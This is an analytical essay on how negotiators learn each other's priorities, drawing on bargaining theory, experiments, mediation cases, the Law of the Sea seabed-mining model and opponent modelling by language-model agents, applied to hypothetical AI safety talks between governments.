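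In theory, even slight doubt about the total gain from a deal can delay agreement. Jackson and colleagues consider a buyer who values an object at 10 and a seller whose cost is almost certainly 8 but might be 0. If the buyer were sure that the cost was 8, they would trade immediately at 9. With even the slightest doubt, the seller may first ask for 10, the buyer may refuse, and they may trade at 9 a round later. The seller doesn't ask for 9 at once because the buyer would take any unexpected offer as proof that the cost was 0 and then offer only 5. Jackson and colleagues restore near-efficiency by assuming that people sometimes make offers at random, which makes a single unexpected offer weak evidence of the seller's cost. In real negotiations, a government that makes a surprisingly generous offer could still convince its rival that it is desperate.

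When the parties don't know the total, being able to offer packages does not always make an efficient deal possible. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) examines two parties and two assets whose values are uncertain. If the assets are worth more together than separately, efficient trade is possible when each party owns one but impossible when one party owns both. If they are worth less together, the reverse is true. AI issues interact too, but governments can share test methods without giving them up, so the result does not apply directly to AI negotiations.

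The parties in the theorem can also pay each other, which lets them adjust their shares without changing the rest of the deal. Governments could, to some extent, use computing power or funding this way. According to the 2016 version, near-efficient agreement is possible without payments if there are enough issues. Finally, the rules must allow packages. ISO/IEC ballots do not allow conditional votes in favour, so delegations would have to propose any trades during drafting.

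### A laboratory test

In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) tested the theory in Valencia with 930 participants, 510 of them in the six main versions of the experiment. Each pair of buyer and seller had three items to trade through a computer. Each person's value for each item was a random number from 0 to 33, so about half the items were worth trading. The pair could make as many price offers as they liked but could not chat. After the first minute, the negotiation had a 4% chance of ending every ten seconds.

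Some participants knew only their own values, some also knew the total possible gain, and some knew everything. In each group, some could offer packages and others had to price every item separately. The table shows how often participants traded the items worth trading. A small gain is 8 or less.

| What participants knew | How they bargained | Items with small gains | All items worth trading |
|---|---|---|---|
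| Only their own values | Either way | 57% | 76% |
| The total gain as well | Item by item | 54% | 72% |
| The total gain as well | Packages allowed | 72% | 79% |
| Everything | Either way | 81% | 82% |

The results supported the theory on items with small gains, where it predicts a difference. Knowing the total helped only people who could offer packages, and they did almost as well as people who knew everything (72% versus 81%, a difference that was not statistically significant). Packages helped only in negotiations where two or three items were worth trading, as the theory predicts.

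But packages made no significant difference to people who knew only their own values. Their situation was the closest to that of delegations in AI talks, so this result is a reason to doubt that packages alone will save many agreements. The offers may still have revealed something about preferences, because the experimenters measured trades, not what participants learned about each other. Delegations can also talk, and they start out knowing something about each other's interests.

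People with more information traded fewer of the items with gains above 15. Those who knew only their own values traded 91% of these items, compared with 85% for those who knew the total and could offer packages, and 79% for those who knew everything. These missed trades offset the improvement on items with small gains. In all six versions, pairs achieved between 75% and 82% of the possible gain, with no significant differences between versions.

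Bochet and colleagues attribute the harm to risk-taking and disputes over fairness. After the bargaining, they asked each participant to choose a gamble and to propose a division of some money with another person. When participants knew the total, pairs who preferred riskier gambles reached fewer agreements, and so did pairs in which someone had proposed to keep more than half the money. Neither trait made a difference among those who knew only their own values. People who know the total can calculate what share an offer gives them, and some will risk a breakdown to get a larger share. Similarly, the strikes in Thompson and Loewenstein's study lasted longer when the students' ideas of a fair wage were more self-serving.

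The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because nobody can assign people a taste for risk. But the experimenters checked that the version a person had played and the amount they had earned did not affect their later answers. They recommend establishing a norm of fairness early and avoiding fixed deadlines, which reward brinkmanship. Governments would find it difficult to establish such a norm because they have no common unit for measuring an equal share. The lack of a common unit could make disputes over shares less likely to start, or harder to settle once they do.

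The participants did not use packages as the theory predicted. They usually started with offers on single items, and when they turned to packages they demanded a larger share of the gain. These demands came down only after several rounds of offers. When each pair had only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, the option to offer packages made no difference. The need for several rounds is a problem for an annual forum like the UN's Global Dialogue, unless governments exchange drafts between sessions.

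Recipients were much more likely to accept an offer that met their last demand halfway. Meeting halfway works for setting the price of a package whose contents both sides like, but less well for choosing the contents. In the invented example, meeting halfway on every issue produces the draft worth 50 points to each party, which A and B both refuse.

### Evidence from richer negotiations

Most negotiation exercises are closer to diplomacy than Bochet's was, because participants can talk, argue and explain. Yao and colleagues combined 42 samples, totalling 1,728 pairs, to see whether the kind of offers people made predicted their joint gain. They counted any offer covering at least two issues as a multi-issue offer.

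Pairs that made more multi-issue offers achieved higher joint gains (a correlation of 0.31), while pairs that made more single-issue offers achieved lower ones (−0.23). The correlation for multi-issue offers was just as strong after the researchers controlled for how much the negotiators had told each other directly. It was similar in Western and non-Western samples (0.32 and 0.35). Among executives, who are perhaps the closest to diplomats, it was 0.46, though that figure comes from only four samples.

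A correlation of 0.31 means that multi-issue offers account for about a tenth of the variation in joint gain. Part of this correlation could arise because negotiators who already understand each other find it easier to put together a good package. Every sample that measured multi-issue offers had only two parties, and the only one with teams on both sides showed no clear relationship. The evidence is therefore weakest for talks in which many delegations must agree.

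Experiments that control how people bargain give some support to a causal effect. According to Yao and colleagues, older studies found that people told to offer only packages did better than people who had to settle one issue at a time. The evidence on offering several packages at once, as State A did, is less encouraging. In experiments that Geoffrey Leonardelli and others published in 2019, opening with several packages pulled the talks towards the opener's terms more strongly than opening with one, but the effects on joint gain were mixed.

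Yao and colleagues also ran two studies in China. In one, 48 pairs of senior managers negotiated the sale of a cartoon series to a television station. Managers who trusted people less made a larger share of their offers as packages. Joint gain depended on whether a package traded the two issues that the sides valued differently, and packages without this trade had no significant correlation with joint gain. Those packages may still have helped negotiators learn from refusals, because the pairs that did best tended to make more of them in the second quarter of the talks and then move to packages with the right trade in the last quarter.

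In the other study, the researchers told some of 69 pairs of students that their counterpart had answered an earlier questionnaire honestly, and told the rest that they could not judge the counterpart's honesty. The less trusting pairs used more packages, and both groups achieved almost the same average joint gain. Rivals who will not tell each other their priorities may therefore still be able to reach a good deal by using packages. But the researchers varied trust, not the use of packages, so the study is only indirect evidence that packages made up for the lack of trust. In both studies, packages improved understanding of the counterpart's priorities only among people who tended to look at things as a whole instead of part by part.

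Researchers disagree about how much people can learn from offers. *Integrative Negotiation* (Chang, Hwang and Krasa, 2024) cites a 2016 review by Jeanne Brett and Leigh Thompson, which argued that exchanging information indirectly in this way does not usually help negotiators find joint gains. Brett also co-wrote the more optimistic 2021 paper. A delegation that has a counterpart's trust should probably still ask about priorities directly and use packages to check the answers.

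### Whether to settle the easy issues first

Diplomats often start with the issues that are easiest to agree on. Early agreements can build trust and give leaders something to announce, and the parties keep them if the talks later collapse. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 fits this pattern, since both governments wanted rules on reporting incidents.

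Theory mostly favours negotiating issues together. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2006) compared three procedures for two computer agents unsure of each other's preferences: settling all the issues as a package, at the same time but independently, or one after another. The package was the best procedure for each agent and the only one that always produced a Pareto-efficient deal. Settling the issues one by one could also take longer.

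If an issue is easy to concede because one side barely cares about it, that side should save it for a trade. Confidentiality is easy for A to concede because A loses only 20 points by granting it in full. But if A grants it early and permanently, B gains 50 points and A loses its best means of getting B to accept full testing, which is worth 50 points to A.

Alerts are easy to agree on because every party wants them and needs nothing in return, but settling them first affects the rest of the talks. Suppose the three parties put full alerts into effect first and otherwise keep what each has without a deal. A would then have 75 points, B 82 and C 60. A and B would have no reason to continue, since the full agreement gives them only 70 each, and C would miss out on the 10 extra points it would have gained. The early deal gives the three parties more points in total, 217 instead of 210, but C's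 technical support depended on A and B wanting alerts. Countries without frontier developers may therefore have good reason to object when the major powers settle their shared interests separately.

Bochet and colleagues advise negotiators not to "start simple". They argue that an early deal on one item leaves less to combine with the others, and that the parties then no longer know how much gain remains. However, they did not assign some pairs to begin with easy items and others to begin with packages. Their participants were also anonymous and changed partners every round, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether an early success helps build a relationship, which is the main benefit diplomats hope for.

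Delegations can report progress on easy issues and still trade on them by agreeing provisionally, under the diplomatic rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. But the agreements won't take effect during the talks, or at all if the talks collapse. This matters more for alerts than for most issues, because a serious incident could happen while delegations are still negotiating. A reasonable compromise is to put a measure into effect early if every party wants it and delay is dangerous, and to keep the other issues open.

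The order of discussion also matters for the remaining issues. Chang, Hwang and Krasa note that once negotiators start haggling over price, they rarely go back to looking for joint gains. The United States and China would therefore do better to compare several packages before either commits to a position on any one issue. For example, the United States could offer China a choice between two packages that the United States values equally. The first would exchange test methods and give more countries a voice in the dialogue. The second would exchange fewer methods and leave membership as it is. China's choice would show how much it values a voice for other countries, which its public statements do not.

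## Intermediaries, workshops and shared draft texts

A delegation that will not tell a rival what it needs may tell a mediator, a workshop organiser or the drafter of a common text. These intermediaries collect information that parties keep from each other and decide how much of it to pass on. They can do this for many parties at once, whereas offering a choice of packages works best between two.

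### Asking each party in confidence

In the most cautious method, a mediator interviews each party alone, asks for the least it would accept, and then tells everyone only whether a bargaining zone exists. If one exists, the parties keep talking. If not, they can end the talks and save months of effort, or add another issue to the negotiation.

*The Elements of Negotiation Management* (Nyhart and Samarasan, 1987) describes a computer program that would mediate two-party talks. Each side would give the program its reservation values in confidence and learn only whether a deal is possible. If no deal is possible, the program would prompt both sides for new figures, because the conflict may be real, someone may have lied, or the parties may not yet have made their best offers. Nyhart and Samarasan presented a design rather than test results, and they expected some users to try to manipulate it.

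Such manipulation is easy even when the answer is only yes or no. Suppose the only open question is how many days outside evaluators should have with a model before release. State A needs at least 20 days and State B would allow at most 30.

| A tells the mediator | B tells the mediator | Mediator reports | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 20 | at most 30 | room for a deal | Neither learns the other's limit |
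| at least 28 | at most 30 | room for a deal | A learns that B would allow 28 |
| at least 28 | at most 22 | no room | They may abandon a possible deal |

If the mediator lets the parties revise their figures after a "no", A could start at 40 days and come down one day at a time until the answer changed, which would reveal B's exact limit. The mediator can prevent this by allowing each party only one answer, but then a false "no" can't be corrected. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that no set of rules removes the problem entirely, because the theorem also applies to trusted brokers.

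### When a mediator's word is believed

A mediator who says more than yes or no needs the parties to believe them. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued for using a mediator who is not neutral, contrary to the usual advice, for the common task of persuading a party to concede because its counterpart will otherwise refuse. He used a game-theoretic model of two parties facing a possible war, but the reasoning also applies to the invented example.

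State A has settled three issues at 1, leaving only confidentiality. It thinks State B would probably accept 50 points, though B might need 62. A mediator who knows more about B than A does is 95% sure that 50 would be enough.

| What the mediator tells A | Confidentiality A offers | Chance that talks fail | A's average gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| B needs only 50 (what the mediator believes) | 0.6 | 5% | 21.9 points |
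| B needs 62 | 0.84 | 0% | 18.2 points |

A neutral mediator who only wants an agreement would tell A that B needs 62 whether or not this is true, because the warning removes the risk of failure. A therefore learns nothing from it and should ignore it. A mediator who shares A's interests would not give the warning if it were false, since A would do better on average without it. A therefore has reason to believe the warning when it comes from that mediator.

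Bias helps only up to a point. A mediator who hates concessions to B even more than A does might hide a real danger that B will refuse. Kydd also points out that a mediator cannot just ask the parties how tough they are, because a party with reason to bluff its counterpart has the same reason to bluff the mediator. The useful information has to come from research, third parties or intelligence. Someone close to A may know little about B that A does not, so good mediators are rare.

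Kydd's two main cases are wars. In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Haig sympathized with Britain, and Galtieri wrongly dismissed the warning. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia. Russian sources said they had told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Neither mediator was neutral, so the cases compare a friend with an opponent and provide little evidence about how a neutral mediator would have done. Kydd also cites a statistical study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which challengers did worse when the mediator was their ally. This fits his theory, but an ally can also threaten to withdraw its support,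 which would produce the same result without changing the challenger's beliefs about its opponent.

In reply, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, accept that bias can make a mediator credible but add other sources of credibility, including a free press. A democratic government that lies to the parties is more likely to be exposed and punished at home, so it has some reason to be honest even if it favours neither side. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, argues that in a single round of talks, mediators with no commitment to honesty can build trust only if they care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and would not lose too much from conflict. A mediator who expects to be used again has a reputation to protect, which should make neutrality less of a handicap in standards bodies than in a war.

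Talks on several issues offer another solution. Kydd notes in passing that a mediator could side with one party on one issue and with the other party on another. In the invented example, Coalition C dislikes confidentiality, as A does, and deep testing, as B does. If C were 95% sure that B needed only 50 points, it would tell A so, because it would accept a small risk of a failed deal to get less confidentiality. A could therefore believe C if it warned that B needed more. C would be less convincing to B about how much testing A needs, because C cares little about testing and would lose a lot if the deal failed. Countries without frontier developers might therefore be useful go-betweens for the United States and China on some issues, if they can find out what each government needs.

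Two mediators biased towards opposite sides may also do better than one biased mediator. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2023) reports that efforts including both have particular advantages in bringing about peace, and attributes this to reduced fears that the other side will break its promises, not to better information about preferences.

### One draft that everyone criticises

Mediators can also learn what parties need without asking directly. Under the single-text procedure, which Howard Raiffa analysed in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), a mediator writes a draft that belongs to none of the parties and asks each of them what is wrong with it. The parties do not have to accept anything at this stage or present a draft of their own. The mediator revises the text and asks again until further changes would do more harm than good, and then asks each party to accept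 or reject it.

The best-known example is Camp David, where President Carter hosted the leaders of Egypt and Israel in September 1978. Roger Fisher and William Ury recount in *Getting to Yes* that the American team wrote about 23 drafts in 13 days before recommending one, which both leaders accepted.

The drafter can learn each party's priorities from its criticisms. If a first draft sets all four issues in the invented example at 0.5, A will complain most about testing, B about confidentiality and C about support, and nobody will object when the next draft strengthens alerts. The procedure also avoids reactive devaluation, since no rival wrote the text. But parties can exaggerate their complaints, and if a party calls every clause intolerable, the drafter can't tell which issues matter most to it.

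The drafter's starting point also matters. Suppose support and alerts are at 1, and the drafter changes only the clause that somebody finds unacceptable, stopping once everyone can sign.

| First draft | Revision | State A | State B | Coalition C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full testing, no confidentiality | Confidentiality raised to 0.84 | 73.2 | 62 | 73.2 |
| No testing, full confidentiality | Testing raised to 0.7 | 55 | 76 | 73 |

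Both texts are acceptable to all three parties, but compared with having no deal, A gains 18.2 points under one and nothing under the other. More rounds of criticism would not correct this, because raising testing or confidentiality further would hurt at least one party. Delegations therefore have good reason to care who drafts the text, even when the drafter cannot impose anything. This matters in practice in an ISO/IEC committee or at the UN Dialogue, where the co-chairs write the summary.

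### Workshops and drafting seminars

Problem-solving workshops are meant to correct beliefs before anyone starts drafting. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman ran many for Israelis and Palestinians. Influential people without a negotiating mandate meet in private for several days. Each side explains its needs and fears, and the other side must show that it has understood them before anyone discusses solutions. The participants then look for ideas that would meet both sides' needs, and consider what would stop their leaders from adopting them. The organisers keep the discussion going but propose no terms. The workshops mostly change what the participants themselves think, and the participants then have to convey what they learned to people who were not there and may not believe them.

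In a drafting seminar, officials attend in a personal capacity and write several complete packages, noting which clauses their governments could never accept. Because the packages are not offers, officials can discuss a concession without making it. They then take the packages home and ask their ministries for reactions. The seminar fails if someone leaks a package and presents it as an offer, or if officials stick to their instructions because they fear such a leak.

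Laboratory experiments suggest that the right preparation can make negotiators more willing to compromise, but they don't show whether it corrects mistaken beliefs about the other side's preferences. Druckman (1993), in *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation*, combined more than 70 published bargaining experiments to compare eight influences on people's willingness to compromise. Pre-negotiation experience had one of the strongest effects, while being accountable to a group had a weak one. The experiments on preparation compared people who had planned a strategy, usually with their own side, with people who had studied the issues with either side. A delegation might therefore become more flexible simply by studying the issues instead of rehearsing its position, without meeting its counterparts. The experiments measured how far people moved and how quickly they settled, so needless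 concessions would have counted as success.

### A shared model of seabed mining

In the late 1970s, delegations to the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea used a computer model to settle part of a dispute over what mining companies would pay a planned International Seabed Authority. The Authority would manage manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore on the deep seabed that the conference treated as the common heritage of mankind.

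Pal, the secretary of the group that negotiated the payments, described the talks in *Financial Arrangements* (1979). By then, delegations could accept a structure with four kinds of payment. Each company would pay an application fee, then a fixed annual fee until production began. After that, it could pay either a royalty on its gross revenue or a smaller royalty plus a share of its profits. The royalty-only option was for socialist countries, which had no concept of profit in their economies.

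The parties had not agreed on the amounts, partly because nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially and so nobody knew how profitable it would be. They also judged the risks differently. Developing countries argued that an authority representing all nations would be more dependable than an unstable national government. The miners answered that nobody knew how a new body would behave. At a panel discussion of Pal's account, a Canadian participant in the talks said that industrialised countries would not accept a treaty that failed to give their companies a decent return. The least favourable terms the companies would accept therefore depended on costs and prices that most delegations could not estimate.

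A team at MIT led by J. D. Nyhart had built a model of deep ocean mining. MIT Sea Grant's *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* (1978) presented it as a way to investigate costs, rates of return and the economic effects of policy options. A delegation could use the model to see what return a mining project would earn under a proposed set of charges.

In Fisher and Ury's account, India, speaking for developing countries, had proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted none. The model showed the Indian representative that such a fee, due about five years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible, and he agreed to reconsider. It also showed the Americans, who had relied largely on the mining companies for information, that companies could afford some initial fee, and they changed their position too.

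The timing of payments mattered because a company and the Authority could earn different returns on the same money. If a company needs a 15% annual return, paying $60 million today is equivalent to paying about $121 million in five years. If the Authority can earn only 5%, receiving $60 million today is equivalent to receiving about $77 million in five years. Both would therefore prefer a payment of $100 million at that point. The rates are invented, but the settlement did move toward later payments. Pal reported near-consensus that payments before production would be quite minor compared with later ones. Some early payments remained because the Authority would need funds to start work.

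Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, studied this and three other cases. He argued that a model that seems independent and credible can help the parties find joint gains and test proposals on neutral ground. They can also say that the evidence convinced them, instead of admitting that they conceded to an opponent. Independence probably mattered here because the Americans relied on mining companies, whose own figures could have been a bargaining tactic.

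The model could not determine how the proceeds should be divided. Pal explained that the group's chairman, Tommy Koh of Singapore, considered this a political question to be settled by bargaining and distrusted supposedly objective answers. That view is compatible with using a model, which can estimate the return a charge would leave a company but not the return the company deserves. The delegations still had to bargain, though within a narrower range.

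This is the clearest case of a shared analysis correcting beliefs in real multilateral talks, but the evidence comes from people who took part or who used the story to teach negotiation. Nobody measured what delegates believed before and after they saw the model. Nyhart, who was not a neutral judge, later wrote with Samarasan that it had helped to bring consensus. They also thought negotiators would learn more by building such a model together than by receiving a finished one.

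### What happened to the seabed deal

According to the publisher's description of *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius, 1984), the talks produced a sophisticated agreement on mining payments and on financing the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. The United States rejected the treaty after Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 and his administration reviewed the whole package. Elliot Richardson, the previous American chief negotiator, described general dismay among other delegations when the conference met that March, because they could not tell whether the administration had already made up its mind.

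Koh (1983), who was president of the conference when it ended, recalled in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* that it had never voted on a matter of substance until its last day. On 30 April 1982, the United States, which had always insisted on consensus, called for a vote and was one of four countries to vote against.

According to *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002), Germany and Britain also rejected the seabed rules. Compulsory transfers of technology and subsidies for the Enterprise were among the most troublesome provisions. The MIT model had given delegations a better idea of what a mining company could afford, but it could not predict what a future American government would accept. Much of that government's objection was to the principle of the system.

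New consultations began in 1990 and led to a revised agreement in 1994, which removed those two provisions and replaced the detailed schedule of payments with general principles. These include that the system should be fair and simple and that its rates should be similar to those for mining on land (International Seabed Authority, 2022). Nandan, a Fijian diplomat, chaired the Boat Paper Group, the informal group that negotiated the agreement. The group took its name from an unsigned draft with a picture of a boat on the cover. Delegations could discuss the draft without knowing whose it was, so nobody had to defend it.

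The Authority has since gone back to modelling. Kirchain, Roth and colleagues built it a new model at MIT, described in *Development of an Economic Model and System of Payments* (2019). Other models existed by then. In a comparison for the International Seabed Authority (2022), the modellers could not examine a Chinese university's model and had to rely on a presentation and the university's answers to their questions. A model is less useful as common ground when each side has its own and the others cannot inspect it. The mining rules are still unfinished. IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules* reports that by 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or pause. They are concerned about damage to deep-sea ecosystems, a different issue from the one the original finance deal settled.

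### Unofficial dialogues on AI safety

AI talks have no equivalent of the MIT model, but one could help. State B's reservation value depends partly on how much a test would reveal about its developers' methods, and technical experts could jointly estimate how much different kinds of access would reveal. At a Brookings discussion covered by China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that the data needed for arms-control talks on AI did not exist and that the two sides perceived the risks differently. Estimates would also need frequent revision because AI changes much faster than mining.

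Scientists have made more progress in agreeing on the risks. Chatham House describes a May 2024 interim report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions by researchers from 30 countries. The report acknowledged disagreement and did not impose one definition of safety. Chatham House also warns that governments can co-opt supposedly independent experts, reinterpret their findings or blame them.

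Other scientists meet to talk. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, advised organisers of such meetings on behalf of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. They had in mind mainly technical experts from the United States and China who speak for themselves, not their governments. Their main recommendations were:

- Encourage participants to investigate questions together instead of negotiating, and split them into working groups when discussion stalls.
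- Keep confidential who said what, and consider naming only some of those who attend.
- Invite people from other countries too, and meet somewhere on good terms with both governments, such as Singapore or Switzerland.
- Write a glossary of key terms, and discuss concepts instead of technical details that could help a rival build more powerful systems.

They also suggested publishing a summary of each meeting. Their reason was that each country might neglect safety because it wrongly expects the other to do so, and a public statement that experts on both sides are worried could correct that expectation.

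The advice to avoid negotiating limits what participants can learn. By exploring a technical question together, they may discover that both sides fear the same accident, correcting an incompatibility error. They are unlikely to learn how much confidentiality either government would give up for better testing, or the minimum terms it would accept. A separate drafting seminar with officials would suit those questions better.

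Scientists may not know their governments' priorities. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government, on average, than Americans have to theirs, and thought this could limit what they could say. Someone close to a government is more likely to know its priorities but less likely to reveal them. The organisers were also advised to ensure that participants understood the limits of each other's influence, so that nobody felt deceived when an institution acted against its expert's views.

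Events in 2024 showed how far scientists and officials can differ. That March, Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and discussed "red lines" that AI development should not cross. These included systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and systems that deceive their makers. An American who took the scientists' statement as a guide to Beijing's priorities would have been surprised by that year's official talks in Switzerland, where the Chinese delegation reportedly dismissed such fears. China's standards committee TC260 has since taken up similar risks, which could mean that the scientists were ahead of their government or that they influenced it.

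The Singapore Consensus of 2025 has a similar limitation. Researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, agreed on priorities for research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. These priorities show what the researchers thought worth studying, but not how a government would rank the issues in a negotiation. At the Brookings discussion, Kyle Chan said that an official dialogue mattered because it needed approval from the top in Beijing, which a meeting of scientists cannot provide.

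Joint statements are also weak evidence that a dialogue changed anyone's mind, because people who already agree are the most likely to attend and sign. Guest and colleagues based their advice on similar past events, research on unofficial diplomacy and their own experience, none of which measures beliefs before and after a meeting. Organisers could do this fairly cheaply by inviting more people than they have room for, choosing the first group at random, and asking everyone to guess how experts in the other country rank the main risks. If those who attended guessed better afterwards than those still waiting, they had learned something from the meeting. To find out whether their governments had learned anything too, the organisers would have to ask the officials whom the participants brief the same questions.

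## Estimating preferences with models and AI agents

A delegation can also estimate what its counterparts want without being told by them or a go-between. Specialists can score each party's position, a computer can infer a party's priorities from its offers, and an AI model can infer them from the messages sent with those offers. Researchers have checked specialists' scores against real legislation, but have tested the computer methods mostly on simulated negotiators.

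### Scores from experts

For the Decision-making in the European Union project, researchers interviewed people who knew how particular EU laws had come about, often because they had taken part. The interviewees identified the most disputed issues in each law and placed every party's preferred outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. They also scored how much each party cared about the issue, which is rarely clear from policy documents. The project calls this salience. The first version of the data covered 162 issues in 66 legislative proposals (Golub 2020, *Power in the European Union*). The parties were the fifteen member states of the time, the European Commission and the European Parliament. The latest version, *DEU IV*, draws on interviews with 119 experts about 113 issues from the Parliament's 2019–2024 term.

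Several models turn such scores into forecasts. The most successful in the project's own tests, the compromise model, takes an average in which powerful parties and parties that care a great deal count for more:

predicted outcome = sum of (position × power × salience) ÷ sum of (power × salience)

In the invented example, State A wants testing at 1 and gives it 50 points, while State B and Coalition C want it at 0 and give it 20 and 10 points. If all three are equally powerful, the model predicts 50 ÷ 80, or about 0.63. The next table repeats this calculation for the other issues and compares the results with a plain average of the parties' positions.

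| | Plain average | Compromise model |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of testing | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Confidentiality | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Technical support | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Incident alerts | 1 | 1 |
| State A's points | 57 | 63 |
| State B's points | 57 | 58 |
| Coalition C's points | 57 | 68 |

B needs 62 points, so it would refuse both. The compromise model has no term for reservation values, so A could not have predicted the refusal from it, even with perfectly accurate scores for position and salience.

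On real EU laws, the compromise model's forecasts typically missed by 17 to 27 points out of 100, depending on the voting rule and the procedure. Golub takes these figures from the political scientist Christopher Achen, who also found that a plain average of the parties' positions did just as well. An error of 20 points is large for a negotiator. In the example, an equivalent move of 0.2 on confidentiality changes B's score by 10 points, which is more than B's margin of 8 when all four issues are at 1.

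A plain average may do well because bargaining in the EU pulls outcomes towards the middle. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén explain in *Evidence with insight* that member states try to satisfy everyone, even when the rules let a majority decide, because each expects to need the others' help later. Governments that meet once a year, or regard each other as rivals, have less reason to do this. The project also studied only proposals that reached a final decision, so its error figures leave out the talks that collapsed.

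In the same chapter, one of the project's models predicted which pairs of parties would swap concessions across issues, and the predicted swaps hurt third parties about twice as much as they helped them. In the example, trades between A and B hurt C in the same way.

Salience scores do seem to be useful. *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, by Schneider, Finke and Bailer, compared several bargaining models on the 66 proposals, and the one that took account of salience predicted best. The models also needed a figure for what each party would get if talks failed. Schneider and his colleagues set it at what a party could expect to get by chance, to stay close to John Nash's original theory of bargaining.

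The scores also come without error estimates. In *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, Slapin simulated negotiations in which one side made take-it-or-leave-it proposals. He added random errors to the recorded positions and checked whether a regression could tell this process from a compromise between the two sides. When the errors had a standard deviation of 4 points out of 100, the regression favoured the true process in 77% of simulations. At 8 points, which Slapin considered roughly the minimum to expect in the real data, it did so in under 2%. Errors partly cancel out in an average, so averaging the parties' positions can forecast outcomes well even when the parties did not reach them by compromise.

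A delegation can accept this if it wants a forecast, but not if it wants to know why a counterpart will resist. In that case, it should at least ask several specialists separately and record how much their answers differ, because the differences can be large. In the project, 18 informants rated the Commission's power under one procedure on a scale from 0 to 100, and their answers ranged from 10 to 100.

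*A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* presents a model that beat its competitors in most tests on EU data and had a bigger advantage where politics was more competitive and potentially coercive. Talks between the United States and China fit that description better than routine EU law-making does, but they have produced too few agreements to test any forecast.

### Inferring priorities from offers

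Bayesian estimates of a counterpart's priorities change each time the counterpart makes an offer, whereas expert scores stay the same until someone updates them. The negotiator lists several sets of priorities that the counterpart might have and gives each a probability. After each offer, the negotiator raises the probability of the sets that made the offer likely and lowers the others.

Suppose State A starts close to the fixed-pie belief. It thinks there is an 80% chance that B gives testing 50 points and confidentiality 20, and a 20% chance that these figures are reversed. B then proposes testing at 0.5, confidentiality at 1, support at 0.5 and alerts at 1.

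A has to judge how likely B was to make this offer under each set of priorities. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, assume that a negotiator aims for a target score that changes over the talks as it makes concessions. The further an offer is from the target, the less likely it is:

likelihood is proportional to exp(−(offer's value to B − B's target)² ÷ 2σ²)

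Here σ sets how much B's offers tend to differ from its target. If A thinks B is aiming for 90 points at this stage and sets σ at 10, the calculation is as follows.

| | B puts confidentiality first | B puts testing first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the offer | 20% | 80% |
| Offer's value to B | 85 points | 70 points |
| Distance from the target of 90 | 5 | 20 |
| Likelihood | 0.88 | 0.14 |
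| Probability × likelihood | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Probability after the offer | 62% | 38% |

One offer has changed A's belief about B's first priority, but this result depends on A's guess about B's target. If A had thought B was already aiming for only 70 points, the same offer would have looked typical of a country that puts testing first, and A's estimate of the probability that B puts confidentiality first would have fallen from 20% to about 8%. A delegation that misjudges how fast its counterpart is conceding can therefore become more confident in a false belief as it gets more evidence.

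The method also chooses only among the candidates on the list. In both of A's candidates, B wants full alerts. If B opposed full alerts in both, no number of offers would have corrected A's incompatibility error.

Konishi and colleagues also use the parties' messages to estimate their priorities. A language model turns each message into a signal, such as "prefers this issue". The probability of that signal under a given set of priorities is the issue's share of the party's total points. If B told A that confidentiality was important to it, that signal would have a probability of 50% under priorities that put confidentiality first and 20% under priorities that put testing first. A's estimate of the probability that B puts confidentiality first would then rise from 62% to 80%. If B falsely named testing instead, the estimate would fall from 62% to 39%. The method treats an offer and its accompanying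 message as separate pieces of evidence, so if a party shaped both to fit one false story, the false evidence would be counted twice.

The researchers tested their method on a simulated dispute over a sports facility, with six parties, five issues and 24 rounds. Of 720 possible deals, only three satisfied everyone, and 21 satisfied at least five parties including the two with vetoes. GPT-4.1, the older OpenAI model that Ali also used, played all the parties in 500 runs of each method. The table compares the results when every party estimated the others' preferences with the results when none did so explicitly.

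| How the agents estimated preferences | All six agreed | At least five agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimate | 37% | 76% |
| Language model guessed the scores directly | 32% | 69% |
| Bayesian, from offers only | 56% | 92% |
| Bayesian, from offers and messages | 62% | 89% |

The Bayesian methods helped more when every party used them. When only the lead party estimated preferences from offers and messages, all six parties agreed in 46% of runs. Direct guessing worked better when only the lead party did it, with full agreement in 40% of runs, compared with 32% when every party guessed.

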